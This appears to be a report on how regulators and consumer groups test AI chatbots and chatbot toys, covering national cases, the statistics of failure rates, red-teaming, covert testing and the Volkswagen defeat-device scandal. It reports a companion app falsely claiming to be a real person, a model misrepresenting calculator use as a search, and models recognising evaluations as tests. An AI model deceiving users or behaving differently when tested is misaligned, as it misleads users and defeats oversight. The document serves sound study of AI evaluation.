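The authority argued that AI systems giving voting advice should meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's list of such systems includes those intended to influence how people vote, but a company that has told its chatbot to refuse voting advice can say that any advice it gives is an unintended malfunction. Even a poor refusal filter might therefore help to keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category. The requirements do not apply until December 2027, and under the amended Act the AI Office would now handle a case against ChatGPT.

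The Dutch authority repeated the exercise for the 2026 municipal elections, this time with five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Parties that exist in only one town often do well in these elections, but according to the technology company Beeble, under 1% of the chatbots' recommendations mentioned a specific local party. A national authority is well placed to notice this omission, because someone testing in English from California would probably not think to look for it.

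### Nine companion and mental-health apps

In February 2025 the same authority published a test of nine chatbot apps that offered friendship or help with mental health. The apps were among the most popular in app stores, but the authority did not name them, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025). The market was growing quickly, and people around the world had downloaded AI chatbot apps 630 million times in the first eight months of 2024.

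*Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) summarises the tests, which covered three areas of risk: whether the apps were transparent and consistent, how they responded to mental-health problems, and what they did in a crisis.

For the third area, the testers used three kinds of crisis: one the user hinted at in words, one the user hinted at through an action, and one the user stated openly. They then recorded, as a yes or no, whether the chatbot referred the user to a source of help. The chatbots hardly ever referred users to official help. DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025) reported the authority's wider conclusion that most of these apps gave untrustworthy information and some were harmful.

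A yes-or-no score is easy to reproduce because two officials will rarely disagree about whether a reply contains a helpline number, but it doesn't measure anything else in the reply. A chatbot would score "yes" if it gave the number and then encouraged the user's worst thoughts, and "no" if it calmly persuaded the user to wake a flatmate without giving the number, although a psychologist might prefer the second reply.

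Transparency was also poor. On 21 October 2024, a tester asked a companion app playing a therapist whether it was a person. It replied that it was a "100% real live person" and, when asked, denied being a chatbot. The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI did not yet apply, and even its ban on manipulative techniques would not apply for more than three months.

The authority had therefore collected evidence before it had a rule to apply. When the Dutch government responded in August 2025, it pointed to the AI Act's coming duties, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A year after the test, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that people seemed to be using AI even more for friendship and mental health. It noted that OpenAI had changed ChatGPT after criticism of its growing use for therapy, but doubted whether the industry's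 changes solved the underlying problems.

The nine apps are anonymous, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on them, parents cannot use the results to choose an app, and no company has to explain a bad score in public. Leaving out the names is still defensible in a survey of a whole market, particularly when none of the companies has had a chance to contest the findings.

### Data and security tests in Asia

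South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission examined how DeepSeek's app handled users' data soon after the app's release there in January 2025, and found that it was communicating with outside companies. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea that February. The commission later established that the app had sent users' prompts to a Chinese company without the users' consent. DeepSeek made the app available again in April after changing its practices.

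Testing an app's data traffic avoids much of the difficulty of testing conversations, because whether the app sends a prompt to a particular server doesn't depend on how the chatbot phrases its answer. The commission also had a clear legal rule to apply, since Korean law restricts sending personal data to third parties. Unlike the Dutch authority, it could do more than issue a warning.

In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published tests of five Chinese chatbot apps, including DeepSeek. It checked them against 15 security indicators, such as requesting excessive phone permissions, and every app failed at least eight. The bureau also tested the chatbots' answers and reported a bias towards Beijing's political positions. It advised the public to be careful. The bureau is not a neutral judge of Chinese political bias, but other laboratories could check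 the security indicators.

### American tests of AI toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has examined toys for 40 years, mostly for lead, magnets and small parts. In November 2025 it included toys with AI chatbots for the first time. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) describe buying four of them for $97 to $199 each. One, a small plastic robot, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The other three were Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot on X; and Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen.

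The group assessed the toys on inappropriate content, features that encourage long or emotional use, privacy, and parental controls. To test for inappropriate content, researchers asked the toys where to find dangerous objects and how to use them.

Kumma told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags while running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match after researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, a change any owner could make through FoloToy's website. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, suggested looking for matches in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Grok refused to answer most of these questions but said where plastic bags might be.

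The length of the conversation greatly affected the results. When researchers raised sex, drugs or violence early on, all three toys tended to avoid the subject or refer the child to an adult. In longer conversations, one toy discussed sex in detail and introduced ideas that the researchers had not mentioned. These unprompted ideas are stronger evidence than a bad answer to a leading question, because a child could get the same material without knowing the right words. An inspector who asked each toy ten quick questions might have missed this material.

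Tests of talking toys have to include actual speech, because typed questions can't reveal speech recognition failures. Miko 3, for example, sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so the quotations in their report are only a sample of the responses. They name the products, the prices, the default model and some of the settings, so others can try to repeat the tests. OpenAI told them that its rules require companies using its models to keep minors safe, and confirmed that it permits no users under 13, although the toys were for children as young as three.

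FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys after the tests. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission does not automatically have the authority to order a recall, and nearly all American toy recalls are voluntary.

### The second round of American tests

In November 2026 the group tested seven chatbot toys. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two other toys failed badly. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers, as it had the year before, and its filters became less reliable as the conversation went on.

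Alilo had said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review, so the new test also checked its repairs. Retesting is one of the more useful things an outsider can do because it doesn't require the company's explanation of what it fixed. But retesting can't show why Kumma improved and the bunny did not.

In the second round, the testers also found privacy problems. Curio's Grok and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The robotic pet also took unexpected photographs of a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that Ropet said would prevent new photographs. That result was especially clear because the testers could compare the toy's behavior with a specific promise, as in the Workado case.

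Other groups applied different criteria and reached different conclusions. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested Miko 3, Grem and Bondu in January, using accounts set to ages from 6 to 13, and rated the overall risk of AI toys as unacceptable. One of its main objections was that the toys were designed to create emotional attachment. Later that year, Miko was able to cite the PIRG group's finding that its safeguards were the most consistent, as Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Both judgements could be right, because a toy may refuse every question about knives and still be designed to make a six-year-old reluctant to stop playing with it.

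### The plush bunny in the United Kingdom

Alliance 4 Children, a British campaign group, prompted a government investigation by testing a single toy, a plush bunny that Amazon and eBay listed for children aged three and over. An adult spoke to the bunny as a young child would, and the group says that it gave sexual responses. The seller advertised the bunny as speaking 66 languages and offered to clone a parent's voice for it. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported on 6 November that campaigners had found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

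The BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds at about the same time. When asked about human reproduction, the toy responded as if the user were in danger of self-harm and said, "I can't help with killing you", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* (2026). A safeguard seems to have been triggered at the wrong moment. The Dutch authority gave apps credit for referring users to a crisis service, but the same kind of reply can frighten a small child who has asked where babies come from. A fair test of crisis safeguards therefore needs to include ordinary questions as well as real emergencies.

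Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reports that nobody could find out who made the BBC's toy. This is a familiar problem with cheap goods from online marketplaces, and a chatbot makes it worse because an authority that can't identify the maker may be unable to learn which model the toy uses, who wrote its instructions or where it sends a child's recordings.

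The British government said it was "urgently investigating" the bunny. Amazon removed it, but another campaign group, Set@16, says it was off sale for only about 48 hours. On 20 November campaigners delivered a letter from 52 members of both houses of Parliament, asking the business secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys were proven safe. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes the letter and a further test, in which a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony.

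In the balcony example, the tester supplied the dangerous words and the toy repeated them. The test shows that nothing stopped the toy from passing on such a message, but not that it would suggest jumping to a child who was chatting about something else. A safety authority would want to test for both and would treat them as separate faults.

By early December the investigation had not led to any announced ban. J. Paul Wright, co-chief executive of Alliance 4 Children, told Giella that the government had the power to act but had not yet used it.

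### Amazon removes the toys

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups and experts had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Daily Voice reports that many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. Amazon first replied that it required outside sellers to obey the law.

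Within ten days Amazon had gone further and removed toys from eight brands, including Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs and Alilo, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter. Amazon announced that brands needed its approval before selling AI toys and had to meet additional safety and privacy requirements. In *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, Ulanoff (2026) compared this to the screening Amazon might usually reserve for fire extinguishers and life jackets. AI companions for adults and a few AI toys stayed on sale. eBay had not taken the same step.

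Amazon's removals came a little over a year after the first PIRG test. The company acted on evidence from consumer groups and journalists. Wright praised Amazon "for acting where most governments have not".

Amazon could act quickly because a shop can stop selling a whole category of toys without proving anything about each one. An authority would normally need evidence against each product and would have to hear from each company. The disadvantage of Amazon's approach is that Miko lost its listings along with the toys that had failed, even though its safeguards had reportedly been the most consistent in the latest tests. Fairplay welcomed the decision but complained that nobody outside Amazon knew how it would approve toys in future. Campaigners argue in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* (2026) that corporations cannot be relied on to decide such matters,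 and call for states to ban the toys.

Two American states had already adopted similarly broad measures. In September California adopted a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain AI companion toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. On 24 November New York adopted a five-year moratorium for toys intended for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February. An inspector enforcing these laws will mainly need to show that a toy contains a banned kind of chatbot and is meant for children of the relevant age, regardless of whether it tells them about matches.

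### What the EU's toy inspectors measured

EU authorities jointly tested 88 radio-controlled toys. Laboratories measured how strongly each toy transmitted and whether it produced signals outside its permitted frequency band, because interference can disrupt navigation and safety communications. Officials also checked warnings, markings and instructions. Counting both kinds of check, 71 toys failed, according to the European Commission. The authorities entered 58 products in the EU's shared database so that their counterparts in other countries could act on the results.

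The samples included children's robots, electronic pets and smart toys. The laboratories tested them thoroughly against radio rules. A robot that told a child where to find the kitchen knives could still have passed if its radio kept within the limits and its paperwork was in order.

The table compares this campaign with the main tests of AI products.

| Test | Who tested | Yardstick | Can others repeat it? | What followed |
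|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting advice, 2025 | Data protection authority | Parties' positions in two voting aids | The method, yes, but the chatbots have since changed | Warning to voters and appeal to providers |
| Dutch companion apps, 2025 | Data protection authority | Three risk areas, including referral to help in a crisis | Similar questions, but not on the same unnamed apps | Public report; government pointed to the AI Act |
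| DeepSeek's app in South Korea, 2025 | Data protection authority | Privacy law | Yes, on a saved version of the app | Downloads suspended, then resumed after changes |
| American AI toys, 2025 and 2026 | Consumer group | The group's own four categories in 2025 | Largely, on named toys | One maker paused sales; Amazon later removed many toys |
| British plush bunny, 2026 | Campaign group | What is suitable for a small child | Partly, if the toy is still for sale | Government investigation and a brief removal by Amazon |
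| EU radio-controlled toys, 2026 | Authorities from 13 countries | Technical standards with numerical limits | Yes, on the stored samples | 22 sales bans by June |

The radio campaign and the South Korean case had the clearest legal standards, and both led authorities to obtain changes or ban sales. The clear standards probably helped. If a laboratory reports that a toy transmits above the legal limit, the company can dispute the measurement but not the limit. A company has more room to dispute a campaigner's report that a toy bunny gave a disturbing answer. It can question how disturbing an answer has to be to justify action, how often such answers occur and what a real three-year-old would have asked.

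Another possible explanation is that the testers have different powers. The Dutch authority was still waiting for its powers under the AI Act when it tested the chatbots, and consumer groups have no power to order anything. This explains less about toys, because safety inspectors in the EU and the United Kingdom can already buy a suspicious toy and act if it is dangerous. The EU's inspectors had children's robots in their laboratories in 2026. Questioning any that could talk would have taken an afternoon, but they had no agreed standard for judging the answers.

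## What a passed or failed test proves about the product

If a talking toy bear tells an inspector how to light a match, one recording proves that it can, even if the next thousand conversations are harmless. Twenty harmless conversations prove much less, because the twenty-first might have gone badly. A passed test can't rule out a failure, but it can put an upper limit on how often the failure is likely to happen.

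A single failure doesn't show how often the product fails either. If one of 20 test conversations goes wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about one in 800 conversations to one in four. Common faults are easier to measure. The imagined companion app told a man to stop taking his epilepsy tablets in 12 of 20 conversations, which gives an interval of 36% to 81%. The firm could dispute the exact figure, but it couldn't plausibly call the advice a rare accident.

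### How often a product could fail after a clean test

Suppose that the bear gives a dangerous answer in a proportion p of all conversations, and that the result of one conversation has no bearing on the next. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations in a row go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is high, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians stop believing in the luck when its probability falls below 5%. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open:

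p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for more than about 30 conversations the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Conversations without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Most failures a day in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

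The last column contains upper limits. A chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day and passes all 1,500 test prompts might still fail 20,000 times a day, or never, and the test can't show which. The same rate matters less for a product with fewer users. If 5,000 families each talk to the bear twice a day, a failure rate of up to 0.2% means at most 20 failures a day.

Whether 0.2% is good enough depends on the failure. Most people would accept that rate for a bad recipe but not for advice on suicide, and EU law doesn't set an acceptable rate for either. Ruling out very rare failures can also take too long. At one minute per exchange, an inspector could put 1,500 spoken questions to the bear in 25 hours, but 300,000 would take 208 days without a break. Software can question a chatbot much faster, but an account that sends 300,000 messages doesn't look like an ordinary customer's.

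### What weakens the limit

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, that they resemble the ones customers have, and that somebody grades them correctly. Real tests usually don't fully meet any of these assumptions, and most of the departures make the true limit higher than the one the formula gives.

Inspectors often produce many prompts by rewording a few questions. Suppose the 1,500 prompts are 50 questions in 30 wordings each. If the bear treats every wording of a question alike, the inspector has effectively run 50 trials, and the limit is 5.8% instead of 0.2%. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wordings per question and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. Even an r of 0.1 reduces the 1,500 prompts to about 385 and raises the limit to 0.8%. An inspector can't estimate r from a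 test with no failures, because every result is the same, so a cautious inspector would count only the questions.

Testing more wordings of a question also doesn't show how the product will handle questions the inspector never thought of. An authority nearly always wants to know a model's accuracy across all similar questions, not just the ones in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between these two kinds of accuracy and warns that they may differ considerably.

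Chatbots pose a further difficulty because they choose their words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked models the same questions many times and found that many questions had a small but real chance of producing a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. If an inspector asks 1,500 different questions once each, the 0.2% limit applies to the average across the questions, not to each one. A question that gets a harmful answer half the time has an even chance of looking safe when asked once. To establish the same limit for a single question, the inspector would have to ask it 1,500 times.

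Testing with long conversations reduces the number of independent trials. In the American toy tests, the worst answers came late in a conversation, so 1,500 separate opening questions could have missed them. An inspector might instead hold 30 conversations of 50 questions each, but the answers within a conversation depend on each other, so this is closer to 30 trials than to 1,500. Thirty conversations without a failure leave an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate.

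If a product remembers earlier conversations, a test on a new account shows how it treats a new customer, but not how it treats someone who has confided in it for six months. Reusing one account for the whole test doesn't solve this, because the product then remembers 1,500 questions about matches, and no real child has asked that many. The inspector needs several accounts with plausible histories, which take time to build.

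A test in English that finds no failures does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in Latvian. To establish a limit of 0.2% separately in each of the EU's 24 official languages, authorities would need 36,000 prompts, or 1,500 per language, which is one good reason for them to divide the work.

Reading 36,000 answers takes a long time, so testers often have another language model grade them. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists scale and consistency as advantages of automated grading. A consistent grader can still make the same mistake every time. If it catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,500 apparently clean answers rises from 0.2% to 0.25%, which is tolerable. But if it never recognises dangerous advice in Latvian slang, no number of prompts will reveal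 that advice. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would also produce about 15 false alarms in a test of 1,500, and a person has to read each flagged answer before the authority accuses anyone.

### Sampling and searching

A representative sample consists of conversations like those customers have, in roughly the same proportions, so its failure rate estimates the failure rate among customers. In a deliberate search, often called red-teaming, testers try whatever seems likely to make the product fail. If 30 of 100 such attempts succeed, the product does not have a 30% failure rate among customers, because few customers behave like the testers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red-teaming finds severe failures but does not estimate their probability. The American toy testers asked about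 knives and matches on purpose, so their results show what the toys can say but not how often children hear it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of test prompts matters. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and replaced the last answer in each with one written by a new model. They then compared the model's failure rates in this test with those after its release. For kinds of misbehaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of the cases where they could compare the two methods. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 54%, little better than guessing.

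The random sample also produced some large errors. The researchers had found that models sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which is a reason for an authority to test the live product whenever it can.

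Inspectors have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is encouraging for a national authority, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or three can still separate a fault that affects one user in 100 from one that affects one in 100,000. WildChat would be less useful for testing the bear, because adults' chats with ChatGPT are a poor guide to what a four-year-old says to a toy. The authority could instead ask the toy company for anonymised conversations, or recruit consenting families to use the bear at home.

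The method an authority needs depends on what it has to prove. Product-safety law defines risk partly by probability, so the authority needs some estimate of how often customers will meet the danger. To show that a photo editor's safeguards are easy to get round, it needs to search for ways round them and record how much effort each success took. A search that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret, because the product may be robust or the testers may not have been very good, and there is no formula for deciding which.

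### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Representative sampling is a poor way to find the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. Yet a product that holds ten million conversations a day would fail this way about once a day.

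One remedy is to test the risky conversations more heavily, then adjust the result for how common they are. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's conversations concern medicines, and that one kind of dangerous advice can occur only in those. An inspector who runs 1,500 conversations about medicines and finds no failures can put an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate among them, and so 0.002% among all conversations. A random sample of all conversations would need about 150,000 without a failure to reach the same limit. The method works only if the inspector knows the 1% figure, which the company may have to supply, and is right that the failure doesn't occur elsewhere.

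Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, instead tried to predict rare failures from the near misses in a smaller test. They estimated each question's probability of producing a harmful answer and focused on the ten most dangerous questions. The difference in risk between the riskiest question in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000 suggests how risky the worst in 100,000 will be. To calculate this, they converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they could extend the line beyond their data.

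Researchers used 900 questions to predict the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for such a small sample, but a factor of ten is a wide margin in a legal dispute. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten questions happen to rank highest. In most of the experiments, the researchers used the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A developer can see these, but a chatbot's customer usually can't and would have to ask each question hundreds or thousands of times to estimate them.

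*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare outputs from fewer samples by steering the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. It requires access to those activations, so an authority could use it on a model whose weights it had downloaded, but not on a chatbot it had only subscribed to.

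Eshra and colleagues developed a method that needs only prompts and answers. Their program generates random prompts, sends them to the chatbot and scores the answers for severity. It keeps the prompts with the worst results, generates variations on them and repeats the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent about one in 1,000 of all the prompts the program could have generated. Multiplying these proportions let the researchers estimate small probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations on models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

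An authority couldn't yet rely on this method to show how often the bear endangers children. Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long or repetitive answers, which a program can easily score by degree. Dangerous advice is harder to score that way because it may appear abruptly. Their prompts are also sequences of word fragments that a mathematical procedure selects, not questions from customers. They caution that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a failure happens in use. The method might help an authority choose which of 20 chatbots to examine first.

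### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

All these calculations assume that the inspector tests the same product consumers get. The Volkswagen emissions scandal is the best-known case of regulators wrongly assuming this.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. According to WVU Magazine's *double exposure* (2016), the team got a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 from two rental agencies and a private owner. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) calls them only Vehicles A, B and C. The engineers put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five fixed routes through Californian cities, along a motorway and up a mountain.

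One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on these routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The third mostly stayed within the limit, except on the mountain. The first two cars passed the test in California's official laboratory, where a car drives on rollers and follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. They emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.04.

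Volkswagen cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' finding that the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on only during a test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, and in normal driving some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The first notice of violation, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 American cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives an eventual total of about 590,000.

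The road tests proved that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Regulators had the results in May 2014, but Volkswagen could still blame technical problems and unexpected conditions, and it then carried out a recall that brought little improvement, as Claims Journal (2015) reports. The company admitted the truth only after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. In 2017 a team led by Kirill Levchenko at UC San Diego found the code responsible in copies of the cars' software from Volkswagen's maintenance website and from forums for car enthusiasts.

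### What the EU changed for cars

The EU added road tests to the approval of new car models in 2017 and required them for all new vehicles from September 2019, according to the Japanese transport institute JTTRI. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, which has applied since September 2020, also changed how authorities check vehicles already on sale.

Article 8 of that Regulation requires market surveillance authorities to check vehicles regularly, using documents and, where appropriate, laboratory and road tests on "statistically relevant samples". Each country must run at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles must therefore run at least 70 tests. Manufacturers must give authorities whatever access to software and algorithms the authorities consider necessary. The Commission also runs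 its own tests, and may not use an outside laboratory that tested the model for its original approval. It can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*.

The AI Act sets no minimum number of tests, so a national authority could meet its formal duties for years without testing a single chatbot. Its right to see an AI product's source code is also much narrower than the right to see a car's software. A quota of tests wouldn't transfer easily from cars to chatbots, because a car model stays much the same for years after a test, while a chatbot may change within a month. Road tests would be easier to imitate, because an authority can question a chatbot through the same kind of account that customers use.

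### The case for covert test purchases

AI models can often recognise a test too. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but mistook only 5.4% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations for tests. An authority that wants to know how a chatbot treats customers therefore has good reason to buy it and write to it as a customer would, without exam-style questions or lists of numbered prompts.

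The account a company gives inspectors can differ from a customer's even if the company isn't cheating. Inspectors might get the newest version while most customers still have the old one, or a version without the advertisements, the memory or the cheaper model that free users get. The inspector may never learn of the difference, and the employee who set up the account may not have thought it important.

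An inspector posing as a customer can ask far fewer questions than one with the company's cooperation, so it makes sense to run both covert and cooperative tests and compare the results. Suppose a chatbot fails none of 3,000 conversations through an account the company provided, but fails six of 300 through ordinary accounts. The first result suggests a failure rate of at most about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of six or more failures in the 300 conversations through ordinary accounts would be less than one in a million.

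The company would have to explain the difference, and it might offer an innocent explanation, as Volkswagen did. The most likely one is that the two sets of questions differed, so the inspector should draw both at random from the same list. Even then, the comparison would show only that the accounts behaved differently. Finding out whether anyone intended the difference would require documents, witnesses or code.

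### Records that survive a dispute

Volkswagen disputed the meaning of the West Virginia results for 16 months, but they held up, partly because the engineers' precautions left little basis for attacking the figures. Thompson and colleagues checked each car for faults before testing it, set the routes in advance, drove most routes more than once and compared their portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments. They also limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

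An authority testing a chatbot can take similar precautions. Before the first prompt, it should write down the rule it is testing, the questions, the number of runs, what counts as a failure and when it will stop. Otherwise the company can argue that officials decided what to call a failure after reading the answers. The stopping point matters because an inspector who keeps testing until something goes wrong will eventually find a failure in almost any chatbot. The recording would still prove that the failure can happen, but "one failure in 40 conversations" would be a misleading rate if the inspector stopped at 40 only because of the failure.

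Testing many products can mislead an authority in a similar way. If 20 equally good chatbots each fail 5% of the time and an inspector asks each one 20 questions, there is a 79% chance that at least one will fail three or more times and look much worse than the rest. The authority should test that chatbot again with new questions before naming the company.

Repeating a test shows what kind of fault the authority has found. Two chatbots may both answer 90% of questions safely, but one might fail on the same questions every time while the other might fail unpredictably on any of them. The first chatbot has a specific defect to repair, and the second has a more general problem. After more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, researchers at Princeton University told NIST that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy.

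The grader needs checking, as the engineers' portable instruments did. Two officials could independently read the same few hundred answers, including some that the grader passed, and the authority could report how often they agreed with each other and with the grader. The authority should also keep the answers that went well. If the file contains only failures, readers may suspect that officials selected them, and nobody can calculate a failure rate.

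Every record needs a version and a date, because a chatbot can change while keeping the same name. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more within the life of a single ChatGPT model than between successive models, though updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. An inspector can watch for changes by asking the same 20 control questions at the start and end of each day. If the answers shift on Wednesday, the results from Tuesday and Thursday may concern different products. To show later that nobody edited the log, the authority can compute its digital fingerprint each evening and deposit the fingerprint with a third party, because changing a single word in the log would change the fingerprint.

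There is no settled standard for testing AI products. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge. A court judging a chatbot test will therefore probably look at how carefully the authority worked, and the authority should not claim more than its test supports. It can't defend saying that the chatbot is safe, but if the prompts were independent, it can defend saying "We found no failures in 1,500 prompts in Latvian between 3 and 7 December, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.2%."

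Who ran the test can also matter. Under Article 5 of the vehicle Regulation, only tests by or on behalf of the authorities or the Commission count in deciding whether a vehicle complies. A study like West Virginia's could prompt an official test in the EU today but couldn't replace one. General market surveillance law lets authorities use evidence from any source, but an authority that relied entirely on a campaign group's recording would have trouble answering questions about how the group made it, and repeating the test usually costs little.

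Finally, the company must have a chance to reply. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 gives it at least ten working days to do so before an authority takes a measure against its product, unless the matter is too urgent. The company may know things that the authority can't see, such as that a filter was broken for one afternoon or that the tester had switched on an experimental setting. But a company can also use its replies to gain time, as the Volkswagen case shows. An authority can guard against this by asking for an explanation specific enough to test, and then testing it. For example, if the company blames the experimental setting, the inspector can switch it off and repeat the test.

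The authority has to show the company enough of the log for it to respond properly. But a company that sees the 60 questions its chatbot failed can quickly block those questions without fixing the underlying fault. The authority should therefore prepare twice as many questions as it needs, choose half at random for the first test, and keep the other half secret for a retest once the company says it has fixed the problem.

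## What a product test shows about the model behind it

Even the most careful test of the talking bear tests a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. The test can prove that the bear explains how to light a match, and roughly how often. To learn about the frontier model behind the toy, an authority also has to work out which part of the system produced the answer.

### What lies between the model and the user

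When a child asks a toy bear where the matches are, speech recognition software turns the recording into text. A filter may check the text before the toy company's software adds its standing instructions and the earlier conversation and sends everything to the model. Some products also add retrieved text, such as a web page, or let the model use tools such as a browser. A second filter may check the answer before the bear speaks it. Any of this can vary by account. For example, a company may give paying customers a better model or apply stricter filters to a child's account.

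Each part of a product can create a fault or hide one. If a chatbot finds a dangerous web page and reads it out, the danger comes from the search tool, although a better model might have noticed it. In the American toy tests, Miko 3 talked about a shooting game because of faulty speech recognition. A good filter hides the model's faults, because the child hears a polite refusal and nobody outside the company learns what the model had written.

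Even an innocuous instruction can change a test result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems for advanced school pupils. The developer, Z.ai, had supplied an instruction telling the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), scores were 5–10% lower without the instruction.

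Model-level safeguards, mainly refusal training, are in the weights, so every copy of the model has them. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers that detect and block questions about biological weapons, run alongside the model. The developer can switch these off without changing the model, but ordinary customers always get the model with them on. CAISI switched them off when it measured how capable American models were, and left them on when it measured how well the safeguards worked.

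A harmful answer is better evidence about the model than a refusal. If the model wrote the answer, it can do so again, perhaps in other products. A refusal may come from the model, a filter or a rule about the account, and the user may see the same message in each case.

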